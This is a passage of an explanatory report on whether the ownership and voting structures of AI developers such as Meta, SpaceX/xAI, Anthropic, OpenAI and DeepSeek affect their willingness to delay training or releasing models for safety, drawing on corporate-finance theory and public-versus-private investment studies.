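# Ownership structure and the willingness of AI developers to slow deployment

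## Who decides on a delay, and who pays for it

AI developers are companies that train large artificial intelligence models and then use them, sell access to them or give them away. A developer can delay any of these steps, for example to test a model for dangerous abilities or to strengthen the filters against misuse. Delays usually cost money, much of which belongs to the company's owners. Ownership varies a good deal between developers. Investors all over the world own Microsoft through the stock exchange, one man can decide almost any shareholder vote at Meta, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Finance researchers have long studied whether such differences affect how far ahead a company plans. There is much less evidence on the newer question of whether they affect how readily a company gives up revenue to protect other people.

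### Shares, votes and boards

A share in a company normally carries two rights. The first is a claim on money, which economists call cash-flow rights. A holder of 1% of the shares gets 1% of whatever the company pays out, and 1% of the price if somebody buys the whole firm. The second is a vote, mainly to elect the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions, while the chief executive and staff make nearly all the others. Shareholders therefore almost never vote on whether to release a model. They influence the decision through the people they can install or remove and through the way the board pays those people. In a listed company, they also influence it through the share price, which falls when enough holders dislike a decision and sell.

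A public, or listed, firm is one whose shares trade on an exchange. Microsoft, for example, has a single class of common stock, with about 7.43 billion shares according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, and no shareholder owns enough of them to control the company. A private, or unlisted, firm's shares don't trade on an exchange, so a shareholder who wants to sell has to find a buyer privately. OpenAI is private, but its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, is expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

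Whether a firm is listed does not determine who controls it. A founder, or a small group of founders, controls a firm if they can decide its shareholder votes, whatever fraction of the equity they own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is unlisted, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it even though it has raised a great deal of outside money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that 31 investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, bought in at a valuation of about $92 billion in the second funding round, in autumn 2026, and that their joint partnership holds 17.3% of the company. Liang keeps control because he owns 99% of the firm that manages this partnership and the equivalent one from the first round, as 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. Outside investors in both rounds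 have no votes, apart from a state AI fund that joined the first, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. First-round investors may also be barred from selling for five years, according to a press report that Reuters relayed but could not verify in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.

Founders of listed companies more often keep control with dual-class shares, meaning two or more kinds of share with different voting power. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which merged with Musk's AI developer xAI, listed this way in June 2026. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that the public bought Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few insiders hold Class B shares with ten. Musk ended up with about 42% of the cash-flow rights. His share of the votes was roughly 82.4%, according to the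 company's amended prospectus (Fortune, 2026), enough to elect or remove a majority of the board without anyone else's support. By Adams and Ferreira's count, about 35% of American companies that went public in 2025 had unequal votes, against roughly 10% in 2000. Tesla, Musk's carmaker, has a single class of share, and Musk has complained of the risk of building "a robot army" there and then losing control of it.

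### Splitting the bill

Economists use the term "wedge" for the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the cash-flow rights. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026. His shares, as counted in the same document, made up about 13.5% of the equity, so the wedge at Meta is about 47 percentage points. At SpaceX it is about 40 points.

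Suppose that a delay lowers the value of each company by $10 billion. Zuckerberg would bear about $1.35 billion of the loss at Meta, and the other shareholders would bear about $8.65 billion, though they could not have outvoted him. Musk would bear about $4.2 billion at SpaceX. When a controller has a wide wedge, the other shareholders bear most of the loss from a delay, but they also bear most of the loss if a careless release sharply lowers the share price. The wedge therefore measures how far a controller can depart from what the other owners want, but not whether the controller will delay more or less than they would like.

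Two developers have handed part of the decision to bodies that exist to protect a mission. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an independent trust elects most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October 2026. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no claim on profit (the founders' economic stake comes from their other shares). OpenAI says the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of its business and can replace them at any time. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation is also a very large investor in the company it oversees. Its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation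 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delay made OpenAI less valuable, the Foundation's endowment would shrink.

The table is current as of early December 2026. Alphabet's figures come from its *2026 Proxy Statement*. Anthropic's listing date comes from the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

| Developer | Listing status | Who controls it | Approximate votes |
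|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% (April 2026) |
| Meta | Listed | Founder Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% (April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Listed | No controlling shareholder | One class of common stock, widely held |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed since June 2026 | Founder Elon Musk | About 82% |
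| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust for the board majority; seven co-founders for most other votes | Trust elects most directors; founders' share carries 50.1% of general votes |
| OpenAI | Unlisted; offering expected in first half of 2027 | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Foundation appoints all directors |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted; listing reportedly planned for 2027 | Founder Liang Wenfeng | No total reported; nearly all outside investors have none |

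Five of the seven developers are public companies, but only Microsoft resembles the textbook public company, with many owners and nobody in control. Comparing "public" with "private" AI developers would therefore mostly compare one kind of insider control with another. Microsoft and OpenAI are not fully separate cases either, because Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

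### Four places to slow down

A developer can slow down at four points, and a delay at one need not mean a delay at the next.

The earliest stage a developer can delay is training, when it builds the model from enormous amounts of data and trial and error, using thousands of chips. Postponing training postpones the model itself, along with any chance that it escapes control or that somebody steals it. The next stage is internal use, when staff apply the finished model to the company's own code and research, often well before any customer hears of it. Delaying internal use can slow research considerably, because AI now does a good part of the work of building better AI.

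After that, a company may release the model only to selected customers or outside testers. The company earns some revenue and learns how the model behaves when others use it, while most people who might misuse it have no access. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. Some developers, including DeepSeek, also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

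Suppose a company keeps a powerful model off the market for six months while its own researchers use it every day. It has given up revenue but kept most of the competitive advantage, and it has protected the public from misuse by customers but not from a theft or a loss of control inside the company. Whether the company is cautious depends on which danger one means. The four points also differ in how visible a delay is to outsiders. Customers notice a missing product, but only the staff may know that a training run started two months late unless the company announces it, so the public record probably undercounts the earliest delays. Powers over delay can also apply more clearly to some points than to others. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, OpenAI's nonprofit must sign off on decisions about safety and security and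 can block a model's release. Of the four points, this description specifically names only release.

### Is it a safety delay?

A safety delay is a decision to reduce risk by training, using or releasing a model later, or by releasing it to fewer people. Companies also make quality delays, postponing a model because it is slow, makes too many mistakes or does worse than a rival's. A chip shortage can hold up a launch as well. All of these delays look alike to outsiders, who see only that the product is late.

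One way to tell a quality delay from a safety delay is to ask what would have ended it. If the company would have released the model as soon as its test scores jumped, even with the danger unchanged, the delay was about quality. If it had a model that customers wanted and was waiting for better misuse filters, the delay was about safety. The answer is not always clear, because some flaws, such as inventing drug doses, make a model both a bad product and a dangerous one. Companies also have reasons to slant their explanations. A company whose model does not work yet may prefer to say it is being careful, and one worried about its share price might prefer to describe a safety problem as routine polishing.

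OpenAI's postponed share offering shows how safety and financial reasons can mix, although it is not itself a safety delay, since a company can put off selling shares and still release models on schedule. In September 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, also reported that Altman would not rush. By 1 December OpenAI had cut the target for its current private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes. Caution and low investor interest may both have contributed to the delay, so someone who read only the September interviews or only the December report could miss one of the reasons.

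### What a delay costs

The most direct cost of a delay is the revenue that the new model would have brought in. Its size depends on what else the company sells. Meta took in $200.97 billion in 2025 and describes its business model as advertising, so a late AI model leaves most of its income untouched in the short run. A developer that sells little besides access to its models has little other income to rely on. This difference does not depend on who holds the votes, but it can easily be mistaken for an effect of ownership.

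Customers who leave for a rival are a longer-lasting loss, because a business that has rebuilt its software around another company's model may not come back when the delay ends. A developer with a long lead loses less by waiting than one whose rivals are close behind.

Developers rent or build data centres long in advance, so a delay can also leave them paying for idle computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $40 million a day, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If the payments are due whether or not the machines are used, a pause that left them all idle for a month would waste the full $1.25 billion. That is an upper limit, because a developer that stops training can use the chips for paying customers or safety research. During such a pause, Anthropic would also still be paying SpaceX, which owns a competing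 developer.

The effect of a delay on staff morale is harder to estimate. Engineers who have spent a year on a model want people to use it, and many hold part of their pay in company stock. Meta's employees below the top executives had about 115 million unvested stock units at the end of 2025, so a delay that hurt the share price would make those units worth less. A delay can also improve morale, because some researchers would sooner resign than ship a model they think is dangerous.

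A delay also prevents losses, and an owner's willingness to wait depends on who would bear them. Suppose waiting three months costs a company $3 billion. If waiting also saves the company $4 billion in later lawsuits and lost customers, an owner who cares only about profit will wait, provided they are patient enough to count losses some years away. Now suppose waiting saves the company only $1 billion but spares outsiders $10 billion in harm, which economists call an externality. The same owner will release the model on time. An owner will wait only if they care about the outsiders or the law makes them pay for the harm.

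Patience about profit is easy to confuse with concern for other people, because both sound like long-term thinking. When Meta's directors urged shareholders in 2026 to reject a proposal on its dual-class shares, they argued that the structure allows the board and management to "focus on the long term". That claim about patience may well be right, but it doesn't show that the structure makes them more concerned for other people.

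### The question

Counting which companies have delayed models and sorting them by type of owner is therefore not enough to show that ownership affects delay. Anthropic and Meta differ in voting control, but also in their products, finances, staff and founders' beliefs. Any of these could explain why one waited and the other did not.

Showing whether ownership affects delay would require comparing how long different owners would wait in the same situation, where a developer has a model ready for one of the four steps and some evidence that taking the step is dangerous. The model, evidence, rivals, cash, staff and law would stay the same. The only change would be in who holds the votes and the cash-flow rights, or in whether the shares trade on an exchange. These are separate changes, and they could have opposite effects. Nobody can run this experiment on a real company, so all evidence about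 ownership and delay is a substitute for it, and the more that changed along with the owner, the weaker the substitute.

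## What economic theory predicts about owners and delay

Economists can use theory to work out which owners would delay deployment. Most of that theory is about factories, research budgets and pollution, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI.

### A rule for waiting

Suppose a developer has a model ready and is considering a delay of w weeks. Each week costs the company V in lost profit. The delay lowers the chance of a serious accident by p, and the accident would do harm H, measured in money. Only a share s of the harm would come back to the company's owners, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. An owner who cares only about money waits if

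wV < p·s·H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10-week delay costs the owners $100 million a week, or $1 billion in all. It lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point, so it prevents $5 billion of harm on average. If the owners would bear 5% of the harm, waiting saves them only $250 million, which is less than the delay costs, so they release the model now. They would wait only if their share of the harm, s, were above 20%.

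For society as a whole, all of H matters, but so does what users lose by waiting. Suppose users lose $200 million a week beyond what they would have paid for the model. The delay then costs $3 billion in total and prevents $5 billion of harm, so it is worth making. If users lose $500 million a week instead, it costs $6 billion and does more harm than good. An owner who waits longer is therefore not always better for the public. (These totals are probably a little high, because some of the company's lost profit goes to rivals and is no loss to society.)

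The law limits how large s can be. Shareholders normally can't lose more than their shares are worth, whether the company is listed or not. If the company in the example is worth $60 billion, its owners can bear at most 12% of a $500 billion accident, even if a court holds the company liable for the full amount. Lawsuits alone could not raise s to the 20% at which these owners would wait.

The cost V depends mostly on the product and the competition, and H depends on what the model can do. If a less careful rival would release something equally dangerous anyway, p is small, which is why economists also model races between developers. Ownership can change other parts of the comparison. Owners who hold many other assets may bear a larger share of the harm. Owners who are about to sell may give more weight to today's share price than to a lawsuit five years away. Some owners also care about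 the mission and would give up some profit to prevent harm to strangers.

The size of an owner's financial stake doesn't by itself affect whether they gain from delay. An owner with a tenth of the shares bears a tenth of the profit lost by delaying and a tenth of the legal bill if deployment causes harm, so the size of the stake doesn't change which is larger. It can matter when the owner also cares about things that aren't proportional to shares, such as prestige or a clear conscience.

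### Pressure from today's share price

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) contains the best-known model of short-termism. A company's earnings reflect both its lasting prospects and passing luck. Investors can't separate the two, so they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by neglecting customers or charging prices that will eventually drive them away. Each extra dollar borrowed costs more than the last, and outsiders can't see how much managers have borrowed.

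Managers in the model sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keep the rest. They go on borrowing until the last dollar of extra earnings costs next year's earnings the amount c′, where

c′ = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + π·α/r]

Here r is the return that investors require, and α measures how strongly their forecasts respond to this year's earnings. If managers sell nothing, π is zero and c′ equals 1 + r, which is the efficient level. With invented values of 10% for r, 20% for π and 0.3 for α, the formula gives 2.2. Managers will then sacrifice up to $2.20 next year to show one more dollar of earnings today, compared with $1.10 if they cared only about long-run value.

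Investors in this model know that managers inflate earnings, and they subtract the amount they expect. A manager who stopped inflating would suffer the same deduction, so the shares would sell for less than they are worth. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everybody would do better if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't discount them, but once investors stop discounting, a manager gains by inflating. The company therefore loses value even though its share price is right on average.

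A high π can represent managers selling their shares, pay tied to the share price, the chance of a takeover, or a need to raise money by selling new shares. Because unlisted companies may also need to sell new shares, π does not closely follow whether a company is listed. An unlisted developer that has to raise billions from investors every year, as OpenAI has been doing, could face more pressure than a listed one with plenty of cash.

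The other important term is α. Stein notes that investors learn little from the current earnings of a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet, so its managers gain less by inflating them. Some AI developers may also have less reason to inflate their profits. But their investors may be watching revenue growth or test scores instead, and a delay can hurt those too.

The model also applies to AI laboratories inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet. A profitable parent can spare the laboratory from constantly raising money, which lowers π. But investors in a mature company watch its current earnings closely, which raises α, and the parent may cut the laboratory's budget to protect those earnings. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a chip maker that financed young technology firms. He suspects it did so partly because their losses did not appear in its own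 accounts. After accounting rules changed in 1985, the losses began to reduce its reported profit. Its investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although its in-house research budget kept growing. This is a single case, but it fits the theory.

In Stein's model, managers cut investments that outsiders can't observe. Everyone can see a late launch, but few people outside the company know whether its safety tests took six weeks or two. Pressure from the share price might therefore lead a developer to test less while keeping the same release date, and anyone who counted only delays would miss this.

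### The case for market pressure

Many economists doubt that a high share price and long-run value conflict. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* illustrates their reasoning with a company that modernises its plant. If investors expect the modernisation to pay off in ten years, they bid up the shares today, so even a shareholder who sells next week gains. The paper also describes how this can fail, for instance when trades unrelated to the company's prospects move the price.

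Michael Jensen, a leading defender of takeovers, pointed to evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. He inferred that managers who want a high share price have no reason to invest too little. Stein replies that this doesn't follow, because if short-sighted managers reject all but outstanding projects, any project they announce must be outstanding and the price should still jump.

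Even if Jensen is right, the share price would reflect only the part of an accident's harm that falls on shareholders. In the running example, investors who priced everything correctly would add $250 million to the company's value for the lawsuits and lost customers that the delay avoids, and subtract $1 billion for the lost profit. The price would not include the other $4.75 billion of expected harm, because the company's shareholders would never pay it.

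Jensen also argued that managers need outside pressure, since without it they run the company to suit themselves. In some versions of this agency view, managers build empires, investing in size for its own sake. In *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?*, Ljungqvist describes a literature divided over whether a stock market listing leads managers to invest too much, through empire-building, or too little, through short-termism. He and two co-authors tested this question on listed and unlisted firms. An empire-builder at an AI developer would probably want larger data centres and earlier releases. A manager who preferred a quiet life might release models late out of slackness, but a slack company may well test them badly too.

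It can be hard to tell from a company's accounts which of the two views is correct. Stein cites a finding that companies cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which investors use borrowed money to take a company private. An agency theorist can say that the new owners cut waste, but Stein points out that they may have cut good projects too. If investors persuaded an AI developer to halve its testing staff, profits would rise whether the lost work was wasteful or useful.

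### Founders whom nobody can remove

Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), in *Dual class IPOs*, put both arguments into one model, which their working paper, *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications* (2006), explains step by step. A founder who owns all of a company wants to sell shares to pay for a project. Investors don't know whether the founder is talented, only the probability, which the model treats as the founder's reputation. The project can be long-term or short-term. The long-term project is worth more than the short-term one if a talented founder runs it, but no more if an untalented founder does.

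After the share sale, investors receive a rough signal of progress, which is less informative about the long project than about the short one. A rival may then try to take control. With one vote per share, outside investors may back the rival because the long project seems to be going badly, even if the founder is doing well. A talented founder may avoid this risk by choosing the less valuable short project. Dual-class shares give the founder enough votes to defeat the rival. But they also let an untalented founder stop making an effort, since nobody can vote them out.

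Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that with ordinary shares and the short project, a talented founder would produce a company worth $100 million and an untalented one $90 million. With dual-class shares and the long project, the talented founder would produce $120 million, while the untalented one would coast and produce $70 million. If investors think there is a 70% chance that the founder is talented, they value the dual-class company at $105 million and the ordinary one at $97 million. At a 30% chance, the figures are $85 million and $93 million. At 50%, the two companies are worth the same.

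Founders also enjoy being in charge, so some will choose dual-class shares even when investors would pay more for ordinary ones. An untalented founder will choose the same share structure as a talented one, because a different choice would reveal the lack of talent. In an extension of the model, Chemmanur and Jiao show that a smaller voting advantage can be a useful compromise, since a very capable rival could still win control and that threat keeps a weak founder working.

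In newer theoretical work, Adams and Ferreira argue that dual-class shares can make a founder easier to replace. A founder usually knows more about the company than a buyer and can use this to hold out for a high price. If a small part of the equity carries most of the votes, the buyer needs fewer shares to gain control, so there is less to bargain over. The argument applies only when the founder is willing to sell.

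For AI, the long project could be ten weeks of testing that prevents an expensive scandal, or it could be a data centre that takes five years to pay for itself. Dual-class shares protect a founder's freedom to choose either one. Chemmanur and Jiao's model doesn't include people outside the company, so it gives no reason to expect that a protected founder will delay for their sake.

### Owners who care about more than money

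Shareholders are usually people, or funds that invest on behalf of people, and many of them will pay a little more for free-range chicken or an electric car. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, ask why such people would want their companies to ignore everything except profit. In their model a company chooses between a "clean" action and a more profitable "dirty" one that damages outsiders. Each owner gives the damage a weight λ, from zero for somebody who cares only about money to one for somebody who counts it in full. The owner prefers the clean action if

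λ > (extra profit from the dirty action) / (damage to outsiders)

In one example, the clean action earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage. An owner would choose the clean action only if they gave each dollar of damage more than five-sixths (50/60) of the weight they give a dollar of profit.

In the running AI example, waiting costs the owners a net $750 million, after counting the $250 million it saves them, and spares other people $4.75 billion in losses. An owner therefore waits if λ, the weight they give to those losses, is above about 16%. If the owner also applies λ to the $2 billion that users lose during the delay, the threshold rises to about 27%.

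Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave shareholders to do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree when doing good means donating money. But they point out that some damage is hard to undo afterwards. For example, they doubt that Walmart's shareholders could prevent mass shootings as effectively by funding gun control as by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity magazines. Publishing a model's weights is similar, since shareholders can't undo it with a later donation.

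Hart and Zingales also argue that companies listed on an exchange tend to become less principled, which they call "amoral drift". Suppose the clean company above is worth $100 and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it, planning to switch to the dirty action. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so they don't feel responsible and they sell. A buyer with a conscience can't easily reverse this, because they would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would end up with a clean one worth $100. Hart and Zingales conclude that listed companies will underweight harm to outsiders much more than privately held ones will.

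This is the most direct theoretical claim that listing itself makes a company less careful of other people, but it depends on hostile takeovers. Hart and Zingales accept that American law and takeover defences have made such bids much harder. At Meta or SpaceX, no bidder could win without the founder's agreement. Hart and Zingales think that drift now persists partly because directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. Shareholder votes don't produce the same drift, because voters tend to feel responsible for the outcome. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales note that shareholders now sometimes press companies to do things that may lower their market value.

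Pressure for profit can also come from people other than ordinary investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders but left it with staff and business partners who hold a stake in future profits. On this view, even an unlisted company can drift toward putting profit first, because it needs to keep its engineers and its supply of computing power.

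Hart and Zingales assume that owners feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their shares, but a founder who makes the decision alone might feel responsible for all of it. In the running example, a founder with 13.5% of the equity, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's fraction of Meta, would bear only about $100 million of the net cost of waiting, while sparing other people $4.75 billion. If users' losses are ignored, a λ of about 2% would be enough for this founder to choose to wait. But the founder would also bear only a small share of the cost of acting on any other preference, including a wish to be first.

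### Owners with a piece of everything

Owners may also have a purely financial reason to limit the harm a company causes. An index fund, which buys shares in nearly every large listed company, loses money when one of its companies damages the others. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, describe a growing literature in which scholars expect such "universal owners" to press companies to do less damage.

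Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the AI developer, and 40% of the harm from an accident would fall on listed companies. The ten-week delay costs the fund $50 million in lost profit but reduces its expected losses from an accident by $100 million, so it would rather wait. The delay costs the fund less if some of the developer's customers move to rivals in which it also owns shares. Both the fund and the owner who released the model at once act in their own financial interest, but the fund would lose more in an accident because it owns part of the other listed companies that would be harmed.

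The result depends heavily on the 40%. With 25% the fund would only just favour waiting, and with 15% it would favour release. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that funds bear enough of the harm from climate change to do much about it. They gain from company profits, which are not the same as the welfare of consumers, workers or local residents. Tallarita's full article (2023) examines the 30 largest exchange-traded funds run by BlackRock. Even on generous assumptions, they bear less than half of the climate damage that a fund spread evenly over the world economy would bear. India, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies in these funds. Funds would similarly bear little of the harm from an AI accident that killed many people but left large companies intact.

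Funds also discount the distant future steeply. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate losses in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which he considers socially desirable, the fund would pay up to $777 million today. At 7%, about the rate private investors use, it would pay no more than $1.6 million. The choice of rate matters much less for AI accidents in the near future. If the same loss were five years away, the fund would pay about $9.1 billion at 2% and $7.1 billion at 7%.

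A bigger obstacle for AI is that funds can't outvote a founder who holds most of the votes, and founders tend to be undiversified. In a global sample of large technology companies, Dharmapala and Khanna found that controlling shareholders typically kept between about 50% and nearly 100% of their wealth in the company they controlled. Dual-class shares would let them sell most of their stake and diversify without losing control, but they mostly don't. Likely reasons include optimism about their own company and a wish to defer capital gains tax. A founder with everything in one company has good reason to fear an accident that would bankrupt it, but little financial reason to fear one that mostly hurts others. Among the large AI developers, the diversified-owner argument therefore applies most naturally to Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder.

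### Patience without caution

Stein, like Chemmanur and Jiao, writes about patience, meaning how much weight a decision-maker gives to later profit. Hart and Zingales write about caution over harm to other people. Benabou and Tirole draw a similar distinction in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), between firms that take a longer-term perspective and firms that act on behalf of stakeholders.

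In the running example, an impatient owner who counts later losses at half their value would give up $125 million to avoid the accident, and a perfectly patient owner would give up $250 million. The delay costs $1 billion, so both release the model. Suppose ten more weeks of work would also make the model more reliable and bring in $1.5 billion of extra profit over the following years. The patient owner now waits. The impatient owner values the extra profit at only $750 million, which brings the total benefit of waiting to $875 million, so it still releases the model. But the patient owner's delay is a quality delay, so if the engineers finish the improvements in two weeks, it will release the model then, however dangerous the model still is to outsiders.

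A founder who cares a great deal about the public may still release a model early because the company will run out of money next month. Removing that financial pressure would help the founder wait. If the founder cared only about profit, removing it would make outsiders safer only where their safety happened to coincide with the company's later profits.

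## Comparing investment in public and private firms

If pressure from the stock market makes companies impatient, it should affect how much they invest. It is hard to know what a listed company would have invested if it were private, so economists usually compare it with a private firm of similar size in the same industry. Most American private firms don't have to publish accounts, so until the 2010s these comparisons covered only small or unusual groups of firms.

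Investment figures can reveal something about patience, but little about concern for people outside the company.

### The Sageworks comparison

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) is the best-known comparison. It compares 99,040 private firms between 2002 and 2011 with 4,360 firms on the main American exchanges, excluding financial firms and regulated utilities. The data on private firms come from Sageworks, a company that collects their accounts from the accounting firms that prepare them. Each accounting firm passes on the figures for all its unlisted corporate clients, with the names removed.

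The average listed firm had assets of $2.9 billion, and the average private firm had $13.5 million. Asker and colleagues therefore looked for the private firm closest in size to each listed firm within the same narrow industry. They accepted a pair only if the larger firm had less than twice the assets of the smaller, and they kept the pair together in later years. The matched sample had 2,595 listed firms and 1,476 private ones, with some private firms matched to several listed firms. The median listed firm in this sample had assets of $74 million and the median private firm had $64 million, so the study mostly compares small listed firms with large private ones.

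Asker and colleagues measured investment as the yearly increase in a firm's buildings, machinery and equipment, before depreciation, as a percentage of its total assets. Private firms averaged 6.8% a year and listed firms 3.7%. The gap comes mostly from years of heavy investment. In a typical year both kinds of firm invested about 1.5% of their assets, but the most active 5% of private firms invested at least 35.8%, compared with 22.3% for listed firms. Adjusting for differences in sales growth and profitability reduced the average gap to 2.4 percentage points.

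Investing more isn't always better, since private owners may be the ones building empires. A well-run firm should invest more when its opportunities improve and less when they get worse. Asker and colleagues tested this with an equation that, slightly simplified, is

I = β·G + γ·(G × L) + other terms

I is investment as a share of assets, and G is sales growth, used as a sign of good investment opportunities. L is 1 for a listed firm and 0 for a private one. The other terms account for profitability, the year and each firm's fixed characteristics. The estimates were 0.118 for β and −0.091 for γ, so the response of investment to sales growth was 0.118 for private firms and 0.027 for listed ones. When sales growth was ten percentage points higher, investment rose by about 1.2% of assets at a private firm and by less than 0.3% of assets at a listed one.

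Sales growth is a rough measure of investment opportunity, because rising sales also bring in cash that a firm short of money could invest. As a check, Asker and colleagues looked at state corporate taxes, which affect how much profit a firm keeps from an investment. States cut their rates 27 times during the period and raised them 13 times. After a cut of one percentage point, private firms raised their investment by about 4% of assets, while listed firms hardly changed theirs.

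The matched firms still differed in other ways. On average, the listed firms lost money, even before depreciation, and held 29% of their assets in cash, while the private firms earned 11% on their assets and held 13% in cash. Many of the listed firms may have been young research companies with few products to sell and therefore little need to buy machinery. When Asker and colleagues also matched firms on profitability, cash, debt and sales growth, the gap in investment fell from 3.1 to 2.3 percentage points and the gap in responsiveness from 0.091 to 0.078. These differences therefore explain less than half of each gap.

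The result does not extend to the biggest companies. Among the largest tenth of listed firms, the response of investment to sales growth was 0.162, higher than the figure for private firms. For other listed firms it was around 0.04. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all very large, so this study gives no reason to expect their investment to be less responsive than a private developer's.

### Where share prices react most to earnings

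Listed firms might respond weakly for reasons other than short-termism. Managers whom nobody watches closely may prefer a quiet life and avoid the effort of planning new projects. But in Stein's model of short-termism, managers distort investment more when investors pay more attention to current earnings, and a preference for a quiet life should not depend on that attention.

To test the prediction, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices in each industry moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, relative to how far the earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. Accounting researchers call this the earnings response coefficient, or E in the formulas below. Their estimates of how much firms respond to sales growth come to roughly

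listed firms: 0.09 − 0.34E

private firms: 0.11 + 0.03E

In an industry where share prices do not react to earnings news, E is zero, and listed and private firms respond about equally. If E is 0.2, the response is about 0.02 for listed firms and 0.12 for private ones. The small rise for private firms could easily be due to chance, so the gap widens almost entirely because listed firms respond less.

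This is the study's best evidence that short-term pressure affects listed firms' investment. Industries with a high E may be unusual in other ways, but most of those differences should affect private firms too. Asker and colleagues also found that listed firms responded less to investment opportunities when short-term institutional investors held more of their shares, and when they regularly met or beat analysts' forecasts. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the pattern was weaker and only marginally significant when the study divided the economy into 48 industries instead of the 30 used above. Asker and colleagues caution that short-termism may not be the only cause.

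### Research spending

Sageworks doesn't report spending on research and development (R&D), which is a serious gap when studying technology companies. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) uses data from American corporate tax returns to fill it. The paper finds that listed and private firms invest similar amounts in physical capital, but that listed firms spend about 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. R&D's share of total investment is also 7.4 percentage points higher at listed firms.

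*The Long and the Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, explains the method in detail. Each year the tax authority draws a sample of roughly 100,000 corporations, designed to represent all those in the country, and public and private firms must report under the same rules. Feldman and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2015, focused on firms with assets between $1 million and $1 billion, and gave more weight to the private firms that most resembled listed firms in size and industry.

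The R&D figures come from claims for a research tax credit. A private firm that did research but never claimed the credit would appear to have done none, which could exaggerate the difference between public and private firms. Still, a 50% gap is large and hard to reconcile with the idea that the stock market makes companies neglect long-term investment.

Feldman and colleagues did find signs of short-term pressure. In industries where share prices react strongly to earnings, listed firms held back on R&D and long-lived equipment and bought more short-lived equipment. But even in the most sensitive industries, they still invested more in R&D than private firms.

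### Gas wells, oil wells and chemical plants

Studies of a single industry can compare firms that make nearly the same product. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 projects in the American natural gas industry and found that private firms responded less than listed firms to changes in investment opportunities, the opposite of the Sageworks result.

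Gilje and Taillard compared how public and private gas producers invest using two tests, both set out in an early draft, *Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (2012). The first measured how firms responded to the price of gas, which no single producer controls. The second used discoveries of shale gas in particular counties, which suddenly gave firms there new opportunities to drill. Private firms adjusted their drilling when wells needed little capital, but when a new opportunity needed a lot, they tended to sell the project to a listed company. Gilje and Taillard concluded that private firms lacked money for large projects rather than patience.

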